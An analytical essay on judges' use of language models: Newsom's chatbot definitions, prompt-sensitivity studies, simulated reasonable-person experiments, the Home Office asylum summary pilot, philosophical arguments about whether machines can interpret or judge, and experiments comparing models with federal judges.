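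The opinion shows another problem, which Newsom does not mention. Snell's lawyers had quoted Wikipedia's definition of landscaping, which refers to modifying "the visible features of an area of land". The same eight words appear in ChatGPT's and Bard's definitions. This doesn't prove that either model reproduced Wikipedia, but it suggests that Newsom received something close to a definition he already had, rather than independent evidence of how millions of people use the word.

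### Thirty answers about a robbery

Newsom returned to the subject in *United States v. Deleon*, which the Eleventh Circuit (2024) decided that September. Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone, and the court's earlier decisions required the judges to count this as restraint. Newsom followed those decisions but thought they were wrong. He knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT and then Claude what it meant. When he asked Claude the same question again, he got a slightly different answer, which worried him.

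The answers varied because chatbot software usually doesn't select the most probable next token every time. A setting called temperature controls how often it selects a less probable one. Newsom then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each. The thirty answers differed in length and examples, but he found that they shared the idea that physical restraint involves bodily contact or some tangible device or barrier. The variation reassured him, because people stopped in the street would also use different words for roughly the same idea.

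The comparison with a street survey overstates the experiment's value. All ten answers came from one model with the same training and settings, so they show how much that model's output varies but reveal little about how much speakers vary. Newsom also used the same wording each time, so he could not tell whether different wording would have changed the answer.

Agreement on a definition may not settle much either. In the same case, Judge Rosenbaum counted at least five other federal appeals courts that require more than pointing a gun and giving orders, and four that, like her own court, do not. Most of those judges could probably have accepted all thirty definitions and still disagreed about whether pointing a gun was enough. They were also interpreting official commentary on the guideline, so their disagreement isn't purely about English.

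### What happens when the question changes

Researchers have since tested how much a model's answer depends on the wording of the prompt, which Newsom did not do. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract scenarios that Arbel and Hoffman had used. He found that the models' answers depended considerably on the phrasing, according to *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025). Brandon Waldon and co-authors used two scenarios to show how easily someone could steer an answer with small edits.

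Purushothama and colleagues, who include Waldon, then ran a much larger test with 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts. In one of them, a policy covers damage to a car and its accessories, and an accident damages the driver's satnav. Is the satnav an "accessory"? In an earlier study, 1,338 native English speakers in the United States had answered questions like this with yes, no or can't decide. The researchers put the scenarios to GPT-4 and to 14 models that anyone can download, and asked each question in nine ways:

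- The basic version asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no", and another reversed this to "no or yes".
- A third asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered.
- Four asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement that the policyholder was, or was not, covered.
- Two offered the answers as options A and B, in either order.

The researchers recorded the probability that each model assigned to "yes" and to "no" as the first word of its answer. Slight changes in format could produce very different conclusions, whereas a tool that interpreted "accessory" consistently would give matching answers to all nine versions. The models' answers correlated at best moderately with people's, and for some models they did so only under some of the wordings.

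Some of these wordings are unfair tests. A judge is unlikely to ask a chatbot whether it disagrees that John is not covered, and many people would struggle with that question too. The study also required an immediate one-word answer, whereas many current models work through intermediate steps first, and one of the models tested, GPT-4, dates from 2023. Newsom could add that he now recommends asking only for a general definition and leaving the judge to apply it. So the study is good evidence against relying on the chatbots of 2024 for yes-or-no answers, but weaker evidence about the tools judges have in late 2026. Its code is public, so somebody could rerun it on newer models fairly cheaply.

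Purushothama and colleagues also raise an objection that would remain even if models answered more consistently. Newsom's argument depends on models having learned from how people *use* words, but a model asked for a definition is probably imitating what people have written *about* words in dictionaries, textbooks and online arguments. The Wikipedia phrase in *Snell* fits that account. Such a model might still predict ordinary readers' opinions well, but researchers would have to check its answers against those opinions, because a large amount of training data doesn't guarantee a match.

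### Predicting what people find reasonable

Cole's self-defence claim would depend partly on whether it was reasonable to push Price away near a flight of steps. Judges often answer such questions from their own sense of what people think. In *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) examined whether language models could give judges a better basis for their answers. He reran three published experiments with models in place of the human participants.

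The first concerned negligence. Christopher Jaeger had asked people to read four accident stories and judge, on a 21-point scale, whether someone who skipped a precaution was negligent. The stories varied in how common the precaution was and how much it cost. Jaeger's participants judged mainly by what other people do and gave almost no weight to cost, which economic theories of negligence emphasise. Arbel gave the stories to 12 models, each playing 117 invented Americans with assigned ages, incomes and politics, and collected 5,595 valid answers. The models' judgments mostly tended in the same direction as people's, although the effect was not statistically significant for some models.

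The models were further off on the size of the effect. Learning that a precaution was common raised people's negligence scores by an average of 5 points, and raised the closest model's by 2.6. Without the invented personas, the closest model's scores rose by 4.6 points, although Arbel reports that the personas improved the match by about 7% across all the models. Size matters to a court, which has to reach a verdict, because a model that gives common practice half its usual influence will get some close cases wrong. Arbel argues that direction matters more than size, which is reasonable for a psychologist who wants to know what influences people.

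The second experiment concerned a $2.99 charge that a company had hidden in the fine print after telling the customer otherwise. In the original study, by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Roseanna Sommers, 56 laypeople were more inclined than 55 Harvard- and Yale-trained lawyers and law students to think that a court would enforce the charge. Most of Arbel's 12 models gave an average answer within one standard deviation of the lay average on that question. Half did so when asked whether the charge was fair, and about four did when asked whether the customer had consented.

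Counting a model's average as a match when it falls within one standard deviation of the human average is a loose test. The standard deviation measures how much individuals vary, and an average of 56 people varies much less. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation divided by about 7.5, the square root of 56, so a model's average could be seven standard errors from the human one and still count as a match. Arbel reports that some models passed a stricter test of equivalence, but a judge would need to know beforehand which models those were, and the models that did well on one question did not always do well on the next.

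The third experiment produced the most impressive claim but has the weakest support. Sommers described a man who buys an item only to earn reward points and plans to give it to charity. In one version the shop clerk lies about what the item is, and in the other about whether it earns points. People think the lie about points matters more to him, yet they say he consented more fully in that version. Arbel tested nine models and charted three, two of which reproduced the whole pattern. The third, GPT-4 Turbo, and five of the six uncharted models rated consent *lower* when the lie was about points. Arbel discloses the selection and calls the result exploratory, so it would be a mistake to cite this experiment as showing that models in general share the human intuition.

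Even a perfect forecast of lay opinion would not always answer the legal question. Arbel quotes Judge Learned Hand's 1932 opinion in *The T.J. Hooper*, which held that courts must ultimately say what care the law requires, and that some precautions are so important that omitting them is inexcusable even if everyone does it. If a model correctly predicted that 80% of people would call Cole's push reasonable, his judge would learn something useful about community standards but would still have to decide whether the law should accept them. Arbel proposes using models as a kind of dictionary of reasonableness and rejects the idea of mechanical judges.

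### How a summary changes testimony

With testimony, the court has to work out what a particular witness meant, not what the average speaker would mean by the same words. A witness may hedge, as the neighbour did with "I think", or answer a narrower question than the one a reader has in mind. A short summary can easily leave out the hedge and make the answer seem broader than it was.

In an invented asylum interview, a woman is asked when soldiers came to her house and replies, "When the rains started, maybe March." Asked whether they hurt her that night, she replies, "Not that night." A summary reports that soldiers came in March and did not hurt her. An official checking the summary for invented facts might well accept the March date, since the word "March" is in the transcript. A neighbour's letter then dates the raid to the middle of April. Somebody who has read the transcript will see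 that her rough guess was a few weeks out, but somebody who has read only the summary will see a contradiction, which may count against her credibility. If she later says she was beaten the following week, that will look like a second contradiction.

Before the letter arrived, no summariser, human or machine, could have predicted that "maybe" would matter, so there is reason to doubt that better models will remove the problem entirely. Instructing them to keep every expression of doubt and the question that prompted each answer would probably help, but keeping everything that might later matter would mean keeping the whole transcript.

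### The Home Office trial

In two eight-week pilots in 2024, the British government tested a language model that summarised real asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials logged 334 cases with the tool available and 95 without it.

Officials with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies that a review normally takes about 72 minutes. Technical specialists checked every summary before officials saw it and removed 9% of them as inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation doesn't report how many had each problem. An official can catch a false statement by looking it up in the transcript, but can catch an omission only by reading the parts the summary doesn't mention.

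Reviewers upheld similar proportions of sampled decisions from the two groups, and the Home Office concluded that the tool made decisions neither better nor worse. This is less reassuring than it seems, because specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be bad, so the pilot tested only the effect of giving officials screened summaries. If the Home Office used the tool widely without that screening, about one summary in eleven would be defective on these figures. Keeping the screening would take up specialists' time and so reduce the 23-minute saving.

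Users' opinions are even weaker evidence. The report states that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, and 77% felt that the summaries helped them understand a case quickly. Only 26 people returned the survey after the first pilot, and the Home Office discarded the six responses from the second, so those percentages probably represent about six and twenty people. None of the 11 officials interviewed thought that a summary had influenced a decision. They may have been right, but people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and the officials couldn't have reported the effect of an omission they hadn't noticed.

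Alex Norris (2026), a Home Office minister, told Parliament in April that officials must read all the evidence in a claim and that the tool cannot decide claims. If officials do read everything, the time saving needs explaining. Users said the summary refreshed their memory and helped them get oriented, so perhaps they read the transcript once and then consulted the summary instead of rereading it. Perhaps some of them skimmed the transcript. The evaluation relied on officials' own logs and cannot distinguish between these possibilities, although the difference matters a great deal to the applicant.

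The designers also left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the pilot technically simple. Some users complained, and only 42% felt they got the right amount of information. With references, an official could check "soldiers came in March" against the transcript in a few seconds and find the "maybe". References would help less when the summary had skipped a passage.

Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a critical paper by a British campaign group, adds that summarising interviews with people whose first language isn't English brings further risks of misinterpretation. If an interpreter was used, the transcript already reflects the interpreter's choices about meaning. "Maybe March" could be the interpreter's version of a phrase that expressed much more or much less doubt. A summary adds more choices, and an official who checks it against the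 English transcript will not see the ones the interpreter made.

### "You'll be sorry"

Interpreting Cole's text message involves both tasks, because it uses a stock phrase and its meaning depends on who sent it to whom. A model can do the first task reasonably well by listing the common uses of "you'll be sorry", both innocent and threatening. A judge who speaks English learns little from this list, although it could help one who had already settled on the threatening reading.

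A model's estimate of how often the phrase is a threat would not settle what Cole meant by it. Even if the estimate was 5% and, implausibly, rested on a proper count, it would describe everyone who sends those words, including people discussing haircuts. The judge needs to know what the phrase meant coming from a man who was in a dispute with a former business partner and went to see him two days later. In *Snell*, an average over many speakers was close to what the court wanted because the policy's words were supposed to carry their ordinary meaning, whereas the meaning of Cole's message depends on what he and Price had reason to understand by it.

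The file may contain some of that. Suppose a model searches two years of messages and finds that Cole wrote "you'll be sorry" when Price bought a cheap van for the business, and again a week before sending him a solicitor's letter. A clerk might have needed a day to find these messages, which make the innocent readings more plausible. The message just before Cole's could matter even more. If Price had written "I'm signing the lease tomorrow", Cole may only have meant that the lease was a bad deal.

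But suppose Price testifies that Cole once said the same words to his face and then shoved him against a car, and Cole denies it. If Price is telling the truth, the text message looks much more like a threat. The model can set out how the meaning changes depending on which man is telling the truth, whether or not it understands language. But if neither man ever wrote about the incident, the model cannot determine from their messages whether it happened. The judge then has to decide whether to believe Price about the incident before deciding what the text message meant.

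## Is there interpretation that a machine cannot do?

Long before courts used chatbots, philosophers argued that some kinds of interpretation belong to people. Their arguments support three claims that are easy to confuse: that a machine cannot interpret at all, that it can interpret but only badly, and that it should not interpret in some cases even if it does so well. The difference matters to Cole. If machines merely interpret badly, a court could give them his text message once they improve. If they should not interpret it, the court should not give it to them even then. If they cannot interpret at all, their output may still be useful, as a thermometer is useful to a doctor without understanding fever.

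### Meaning exists for someone

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor gave a classic account of meaning in "Interpretation and the Sciences of Man" (1971), which criticised political scientists who treated human behaviour as raw data. He argued that meaning is always *for* someone, *of* something, and dependent on a field of related meanings. "You'll be sorry" meant something to Price, and it counts as a threat only because people distinguish threats from warnings, jokes and expressions of pity. Much of this meaning belongs to shared practices rather than individual minds. Raising a hand is a vote only among people who already have the idea of voting, so someone without that idea could film every hand in the room and not recognise that a vote had taken place.

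Taylor also thought no neutral test can settle a dispute about meaning. Price's lawyer can point to other messages and to the history between the two men, but these need interpreting too, and at some point the judge either sees the threat or doesn't.

The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer used judges as a model for interpretation in general. In *Truth and Method* (1960) he argued that readers always start from inherited assumptions and come to understand a text by revising those that don't fit it. He also argued that applying a law is part of understanding it, not a separate step that comes afterwards. On this view, a judge who works out whether Cole's push was "reasonable" is still working out what the law of self-defence means, and the ruling becomes part of what later judges inherit.

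Neither man was writing about language models, but their arguments clearly apply to them. On this view, a model cannot interpret because nothing matters to it, including a threat, and it takes part in no human practice. It only rearranges the words of people who can interpret.

Taylor's account shows that people set the standard for a correct reading, but not that only people can meet it. Price is the person for whom the message had meaning, but somebody else can work out what it meant to him. An anthropologist can learn which gestures insult people in a village where nobody would insult her that way. Taylor could reply that the anthropologist has at least felt insulted somewhere, which no model has. That experience probably helps her, but the villagers can tell her whether she got the gesture right, and they could check a model's answer in the same way.

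Gadamer's point about rulings is harder to answer. A judge who calls Cole's push reasonable is predicting what the community thinks, as Arbel's models tried to do, but is also helping to set what counts as reasonable from then on. Greater accuracy would not give a model the authority to do that, because people would have to grant that authority.

### Skill that nobody can write down

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the assumption, held by AI researchers of his day, that all knowledge can take the form of explicit facts and rules. People know how close to stand to a stranger, or when a friendly remark has turned nasty, because they have bodies and live among others. Rules only make sense against that background. In the chapter "The Situation as a Function of Human Needs", Dreyfus argued that what counts as relevant depends on what a creature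 needs. Anyone who has nearly fallen downstairs sees at once why it matters whether Price had his back to the steps. A program working from a list of facts would have to pick that one out from thousands of others, including the colour of the door.

Dreyfus mainly claimed that machines would do such things badly, so his critics could answer by pointing to machines that did them well. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, saw "nothing but muddle" in his explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess. A chess program had beaten Dreyfus in 1967, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Dreyfus could fairly say that Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions, which is not how a master sees a board. But he would then be conceding that a machine can do the task well by other means, and a court that wants to know whether Price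 fell or took punches cares mostly about getting the right answer.

Language models are a harder case for Dreyfus because nobody wrote their rules, and they learn from examples much of the background that he thought nobody could program. In a 1992 edition of the book, he already accepted that neural networks, the kind of system behind today's models, avoid the problem of explicit rules. But he predicted that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs and desires and had something like a human body.

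That prediction is testable, and progress since 1992 has mostly gone against it. The insurance study by Purushothama and colleagues gives it some support, because reversing the order of "yes or no" could change a model's answer about who was covered. Few people would generalise like that. If newer models stop doing so, Dreyfus's argument will be much weaker when applied to courts.

A version of the worry about rules still applies to models that learn from examples. Chamberland (2024), in *Automating the science and art of judging*, argues that somebody must formalise judging before a machine can do it, and that automation therefore strengthens the formal side of judging and plays down the role of emotion. Nobody has to write the rules for a model trained on past judgments, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a good answer. If the measure is agreement with past judgments, a judge's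 decision to abandon a bad line of cases will count as an error even when it is right.

### If it performs, does it understand?

Functionalists think a machine that performs in the right way is missing nothing. On their view, a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in connecting inputs, outputs and other mental states, so anything that fills the role has the state, whether it consists of neurons or silicon. Alan Turing had laid the groundwork in 1950, when he proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a questioner could tell a machine from a person in typed conversation. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky found it odd that doubters agree computers do many things no person could do without thinking, yet suspect that the thinking is an illusion.

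Suppose a model explains why "you'll be sorry" is ambiguous, identifies the kind of message that would resolve the ambiguity, and changes its reading when someone finds such a message. A functionalist will ask what else understanding could require.

In a famous 1980 reply, John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in response to the ones that come in. People outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of the messages. Functionalists answer that the whole system may understand, even though the man, who is only one part of it, does not. Philosophers have not settled this, and better models won't settle it, because Searle's story already assumes perfect answers.

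A court mostly does not need to settle the dispute. It should note, though, that functionalism requires understanding to show in the whole pattern of a model's answers, so one fluent answer is not enough. By that standard, a model whose answer depends on whether "yes" or "no" is listed first understands less than its best answers suggest.

### Sounding like a judge

The legal scholar Elisabeth Paar, of the University of Graz, argued in 2026 that producing a text that reads like a judgment is not the same as judging. She relies on Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and behaving in accordance with it. A pupil who copies the answers from the back of the textbook writes down correct sums without doing any arithmetic. Likewise, Paar thinks that a paragraph is an evaluation of evidence only if somebody evaluated the evidence to produce it. Without that process, the findings of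 fact, the assessment of witnesses and the legal analysis are all just text that a program generated from statistics.

If she is right, the Shenzhen procedure goes wrong even though the judge decides first, because the judge decides without working out the reasons and the model then supplies reasons for a decision it did not make.

Paar claims that machines cannot judge, but she does not define judges as human. In her view, a machine could be a judge if it had the social skills to find facts, the legal skills to assess them and the ability to justify the result. She believes machines fail to meet these requirements for structural reasons and probably always will, although a society could change its idea of what a judge is. She also accepts that software can already sort and summarise large case files.

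Part of her case depends on current shortcomings that may not last, so it cannot show that the gap between machines and human judges is permanent. She objects that AI systems apply average solutions to unusual cases, find correlations rather than causes, and know nothing about events after their training. Tools that can search the web and read the file have largely dealt with the last problem, and researchers can test for the other two.

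The argument about rule-following could show that some interpretation is beyond a machine, but it is not clear that human judges pass its test either. Paar acknowledges that they are black boxes too. A judge may reach a result by instinct and find the reasons afterwards without anyone knowing.

Her argument does suggest a useful check of whether the stated reasons affected the result. Suppose a model's draft rejects self-defence because the neighbour saw Cole move first. Somebody could delete the neighbour's testimony and run the program again. If the new draft rejects self-defence just as firmly but now cites the bruises, the testimony probably mattered less than the first draft implied. A court could repeat this a hundred times with a program, but never with a judge. A hundred good results ought to satisfy a functionalist, but they would not satisfy Paar, who thinks the value of judging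 lies partly in the judge's knowing what it is like to be human.

### A stake in getting it right

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher who trained as a computer scientist, distinguished "reckoning" from judgement in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning is his term for what computers do, which is calculation of great power and range. Judgement, for him, is deliberation by someone who is committed to the truth about the world and takes responsibility for acting on it. A person with judgement knows that a description of a thing is not the thing, and will abandon the description when it turns out to be wrong. Smith thought that AI systems, including those that learn from data, only reckon, but he did not claim to have proved that a machine with judgement is impossible to build. He also worried that people would be so impressed by reckoning that they would come to expect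 nothing more from each other.

Judges must not have a stake in who wins, but Smith means a stake in getting the decision right. A judge who discovers that the summary has "March" where the witness said "maybe March" should be bothered, because a real woman's claim depends on the date. Engineers can reproduce part of this by building a program that checks its summary against the transcript and corrects the date, but better checking won't settle whether the program cares. Even when the checking is excellent, caring may add persistence, so that a judge keeps checking when nobody has asked. It may also add responsibility, since someone who never cared about the result is poorly suited to answer for it.

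In 2026, Sonali Chakravarti, who studies juries at Wesleyan University, applied Smith's distinction to jurors. She begins with the film *Mercy*, in which an AI judge gives a policeman a "guilt score" of 97.5% and will execute him unless he lowers it to 92%. A system like that measures the *quantity* of uncertainty. She argues that jurors must also attend to its quality and work out whether their doubt calls for more discussion or means that the prosecution has not proved its case.

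Two jurors in Cole's case could both be 80% sure that he attacked Price. One hesitates because nobody has compared the neighbour's account with the photographs, and she wants the jury to talk it through. The other has gone over everything twice and still finds Cole's story believable. Only the second juror is ready to vote, but a score of 80% does not show this difference.

This part of Chakravarti's argument is weaker than it looks, because a machine doesn't have to report a single number. Statisticians already separate uncertainty that more information would reduce from uncertainty that would remain. A language model can list questions that nobody has asked, and better models will presumably do this better.

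Another part does not depend on what a machine can report. Jurors know that they may be about to hurt an innocent person, and Chakravarti thinks this knowledge is part of judging. She draws on the historian James Whitman, who traces reasonable doubt to medieval Christians who feared that judging and punishing belonged to God. Requiring a unanimous verdict let twelve people share the moral burden. If the doctrine existed to comfort frightened jurors, a machine does not need it, and some might call that an advantage. Chakravarti answers that a community that imposes punishment should have to feel the weight of doing so. Her argument is about what people owe to those they punish, so better software would not resolve it.

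### Could, but should not

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was willing to concede almost every ability to machines. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) describes how startled Weizenbaum was that people became emotionally involved with it so quickly.

His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) separates deciding from choosing. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* describes deciding as computation, which people can program, and choosing as the product of judgement, which can include emotions and other non-mathematical factors. The distinction now works better as a claim about who makes the choice than as a description of what goes into a computer. If Price's sister describes her grief in writing, the words become numbers like any others and can change a model's output.

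Weizenbaum's central claim is moral. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes him as writing that computers can make judicial decisions and may sometimes get them right, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". When the computer scientist John McCarthy attacked his book, Weizenbaum confirmed in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) that "should not" was one of its main points and repeated that he could see no upper limit on a computer's intelligence. He thought this intelligence would still be alien to some human affairs, because a computer cannot learn about the world by growing up in it as a person does.

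In the passage that Berry quotes, he also argues that since nobody *now* knows how to make computers wise, nobody ought *now* to give them tasks that demand wisdom. That argument would no longer apply if someone found a way to make them wise, but the argument from an alien upbringing still would, at least while machines and people come by their knowledge so differently.

McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, offered the counterexample that deaf-blind people experience the world very differently but still develop a view of it surprisingly like everyone else's. This shows that a mind can reach a normal understanding from limited sensory input. But deaf-blind people also have families, get hungry and know that they will die, so the example is weak evidence about something that has only the limited input. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's second round*, McCarthy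 (1986) added that he put no limit on how well a program might learn about people by experiment.

Weizenbaum and McCarthy came closest to their real disagreement when they argued about the word "cure". Weizenbaum opposed psychotherapy by machine even if it cured people, and pointed out that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders while doing terrible harm. McCarthy preferred to say that an operation which destroys part of someone's personality has not cured them. The definition matters because, if every harm from using a machine counts as a failure to do the job properly, the objection that a machine should not do the job becomes the objection that it does not do it well enough, which a better machine could overcome.

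Suppose a program sentences Cole to fourteen months, as a careful judge would have, but bases the sentence on an irrelevant pattern in how the police typed the file. Weizenbaum would reject the sentence because of its basis, and McCarthy could too, on the ground that sentencing includes using the proper considerations. Now suppose another program reaches fourteen months from the harm, Cole's record and the other things a judge should consider. McCarthy has no objection left, but Weizenbaum still does and needs to explain it. The best candidate is his fear that machine therapy would teach patients to see themselves as objects, which could also apply to defendants. That fear is a prediction about people, and his reply to McCarthy supports it with an analogy to surgeons rather than a study. Whether such a sentence would wrong Cole even if he never felt like an object is a separate question about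 what courts owe defendants.

### Using a tool that does not understand

A court could accept that machines understand nothing and still use them. Judge Newsom was right to consult dictionaries about the word "landscaping", even though dictionaries don't understand it. One sceptic, writing in The American Scholar, insists that computers do not think at all but readily says that they do valuable things for people. On this view, the arguments from Taylor to Paar might all be correct and still give a judge no reason to stop using machines.

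The reply works well for a tool that finds evidence. If a search turns up Cole's old message about the van, the judge can read the message, and it doesn't matter whether the search program knew what a van was. The reply works less well when the tool's output is an interpretation, such as "Cole threatened Price". A judge who relies on that sentence needs some reason to believe the tool gets such interpretations right.

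Winter (2022), in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, sensibly suggests that AI needs only to be better than human judges, not perfect. His main example is an algorithm that outperformed New York judges at predicting which defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released on bail. That comparison is possible because researchers can check what released defendants did. There may never be an equivalent check for the meaning of Cole's message. Researchers can compare a model's reading with judges' readings, but if they disagree, somebody has to interpret the message again to decide which is right.

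### Whole decisions or single steps

These arguments would keep different amounts of the work in human hands.

| Argument | Claim about machines | Effect of better models | What it keeps for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Gadamer | Cannot interpret | Weakens the claim about finding meanings, but not the one about making them | Disputed meanings, and standards such as "reasonable" |
| Dreyfus | Interpret badly without a body and human needs | Weakens it greatly | Inference and credibility, while people do them better |
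| Paar | Cannot judge, as societies now understand judging | Weakens the list of shortcomings, but not the demand for human understanding | The decision and its reasons, together |
| Smith | Cannot judge with present designs | Weakens it only if new designs have commitments of their own | Any decision that needs responsibility as well as calculation |
| Chakravarti | Cannot do a juror's task, and people should not want them to | Weakens the point about kinds of doubt, but not the one about moral weight | The verdict and the deliberation before it |
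| Weizenbaum | Should not do tasks that demand wisdom | Leaves the permanent version untouched | Whole tasks, such as sentencing |

The arguments that would hold up best if models improved mostly concern the verdict or the sentence. They apply much less to the earlier steps, where a machine is most likely to be used. Chakravarti expects AI to help find patterns in large amounts of evidence, and Paar allows it to summarise. A jury could read an AI summary that called Cole's message a threat, and then agonise over his guilt exactly as Chakravarti hopes.

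Taylor and Gadamer are more helpful here, although their claim that only people can interpret is easier to attack. Both held that a reader understands the parts of a text through the whole and the whole through its parts. A judge who sees only the extracts a program selected therefore lacks some of the context needed to understand them. That supports a duty to read the file, like the one in the English guidance, more than a ban on the tools. A judge could use a model's suggestion that "you'll be sorry" was about a lease, provided the judge had read enough of the two men's messages to be able to reject it.

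## How do language models decide cases compared with judges?

Researchers have started to give language models the same cases that earlier studies gave to judges. These experiments can show what changes a model's decision and whether the same things change a judge's, but they can't settle whether the model understands the case. The best-known ones repeat two studies of American federal judges whose results were already surprising.

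### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, asked 31 US federal judges to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. Each judge had 55 minutes and saw one of four versions of the file. The versions differed in whether a fairly weak precedent supported the trial court's ruling, and in whether details irrelevant to the legal question made the defendant seem sympathetic or unsympathetic.

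Law professors surveyed predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the ruling differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned what the defendant was like.

Only about 15 judges saw each defendant, so the gap is roughly seven votes, with a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. The study is decent evidence that the portrayal mattered, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much. It could also have missed a moderate effect of precedent, but *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) reports a similar experiment on 299 judges from seven countries that also found no such effect. Because the precedent in the first study was weak, a judge who gave it little weight wasn't necessarily ignoring the law.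 Whether the judges were wrong to respond to the defendant is a separate question, which depends on what role emotion should have in judging.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) reports the same experiment on 91 students from elite American law schools. Unlike the judges, the students followed the precedent rather than the sympathetic portrayal, and they worked through the documents in a different pattern.

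### GPT-4o decides the same appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the appeal to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. The precedent strongly affected its decisions and the portrayal of the defendant did not, so it decided like the students rather than the judges. Posner and Saran then tried to make it behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly telling it to consider sympathy, as they explain in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts, but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

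Posner and Saran argue that because GPT-4o decided as the students did, it must be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals. But professionals could be better judges overall and still be worse at ignoring a likeable defendant, just as an experienced driver is safer than a learner but may well signal less often. Posner and Saran reply that judges depart from rules to avoid bad outcomes. That is surely true of some cases, but in this experiment the defendant's legally relevant conduct was the same in both portrayals, so it is hard to say what bad outcome the judges were avoiding.

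It is also unclear why GPT-4o decided this way. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner suggested that models learn the "official story" of law. They train on published opinions, which contain formal reasoning and leave out whatever else influenced the judge. The war crimes study fits this explanation well, since the judges who responded to the defendant wrote nothing about it for a model to learn from. But AI companies also train their models to follow instructions and to avoid treating people differently because of irrelevant traits, which could produce the same result. Testing a model before and after this later training would help separate the two explanations.

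### Kansas or Nebraska?

Judges may not respond to sympathy in most cases. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the judges' decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did. They had registered their plan in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the most favorable comparison after seeing the data.

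The judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the claim. American states decide this differently. Under a typical rule, the court applies the law of the state where the accident happened. Under a typical standard, it applies the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute, which depends on where the people involved live and other factors. The researchers varied where the accident happened, which doctrine the judge had to apply, and which side the case file made more sympathetic.

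Posner and Saran used this case in a second paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, although some other models did not. The 61 judges reached it 52% of the time. The only possible answers were Kansas and Nebraska, and the correct one differed between judges, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, but even 65% would be a poor score on a question with a right answer.

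The legal question may not always have had a right answer. Posner and Saran followed Klerman and Spamann in counting any departure from the law as an error, which lets them measure models and judges on the same scale. They concede that calling a departure an error can mislead when the law sets a standard, because a judge who departs from the obvious reading may be using the discretion that the standard gives.

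Suppose two friends from Nebraska drive to a concert in Kansas, and the driver hits a tree. Under the rule, Kansas law applies. Under the standard, one judge might choose Kansas law because the crash happened there, and another might choose Nebraska law because both friends live there and the driver insured the car there. Marking the second judge wrong assumes that the place of the crash matters more, but the standard leaves that question to the judge.

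This objection explains only some of the 52%. The judges did a little better under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. They still made mistakes under the rule, where they had no such discretion. If they had been bending the law to help the more deserving side, sympathy should have affected their decisions, and Klerman and Spamann found no sign that it did. Many of the judges probably got a technical question wrong. Federal judges normally have clerks to research questions like this, so they may do better in practice than they did in 50 minutes alone with a file.

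GPT-5's perfect score comes from one narrow question that textbooks explain how to answer. Its training data may also have included the case and the intended answer, since Klerman and Spamann published their experiment in 2022. Still, a court deciding which state's law applies could reasonably treat the result as a reason to have a model check the judge's answer.

### Law or justice, depending on the prompt

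A model might apply the law so strictly only because someone told it to. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested this in six experiments comparing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The experiments used short written cases and produced about 50,000 decisions.

In these cases, following the legal rule would lead to an unfair result. In a hypothetical example, a lease requires notice by the first of the month, but the tenant gives it on the second because she was in hospital. People tend to give some weight to both the deadline and her reason for missing it. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rule when told to decide by justice.

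"Formalist" describes these models' behaviour under one kind of instruction, but under another they would excuse almost anyone. A judge who asks a model to "apply the lease" and a judge who asks it for "a fair result" may get opposite answers, and neither may realise that the wording determined the answer. Human judges seldom choose so completely between law and fairness, and one who did would probably be expected to defend the choice in writing.

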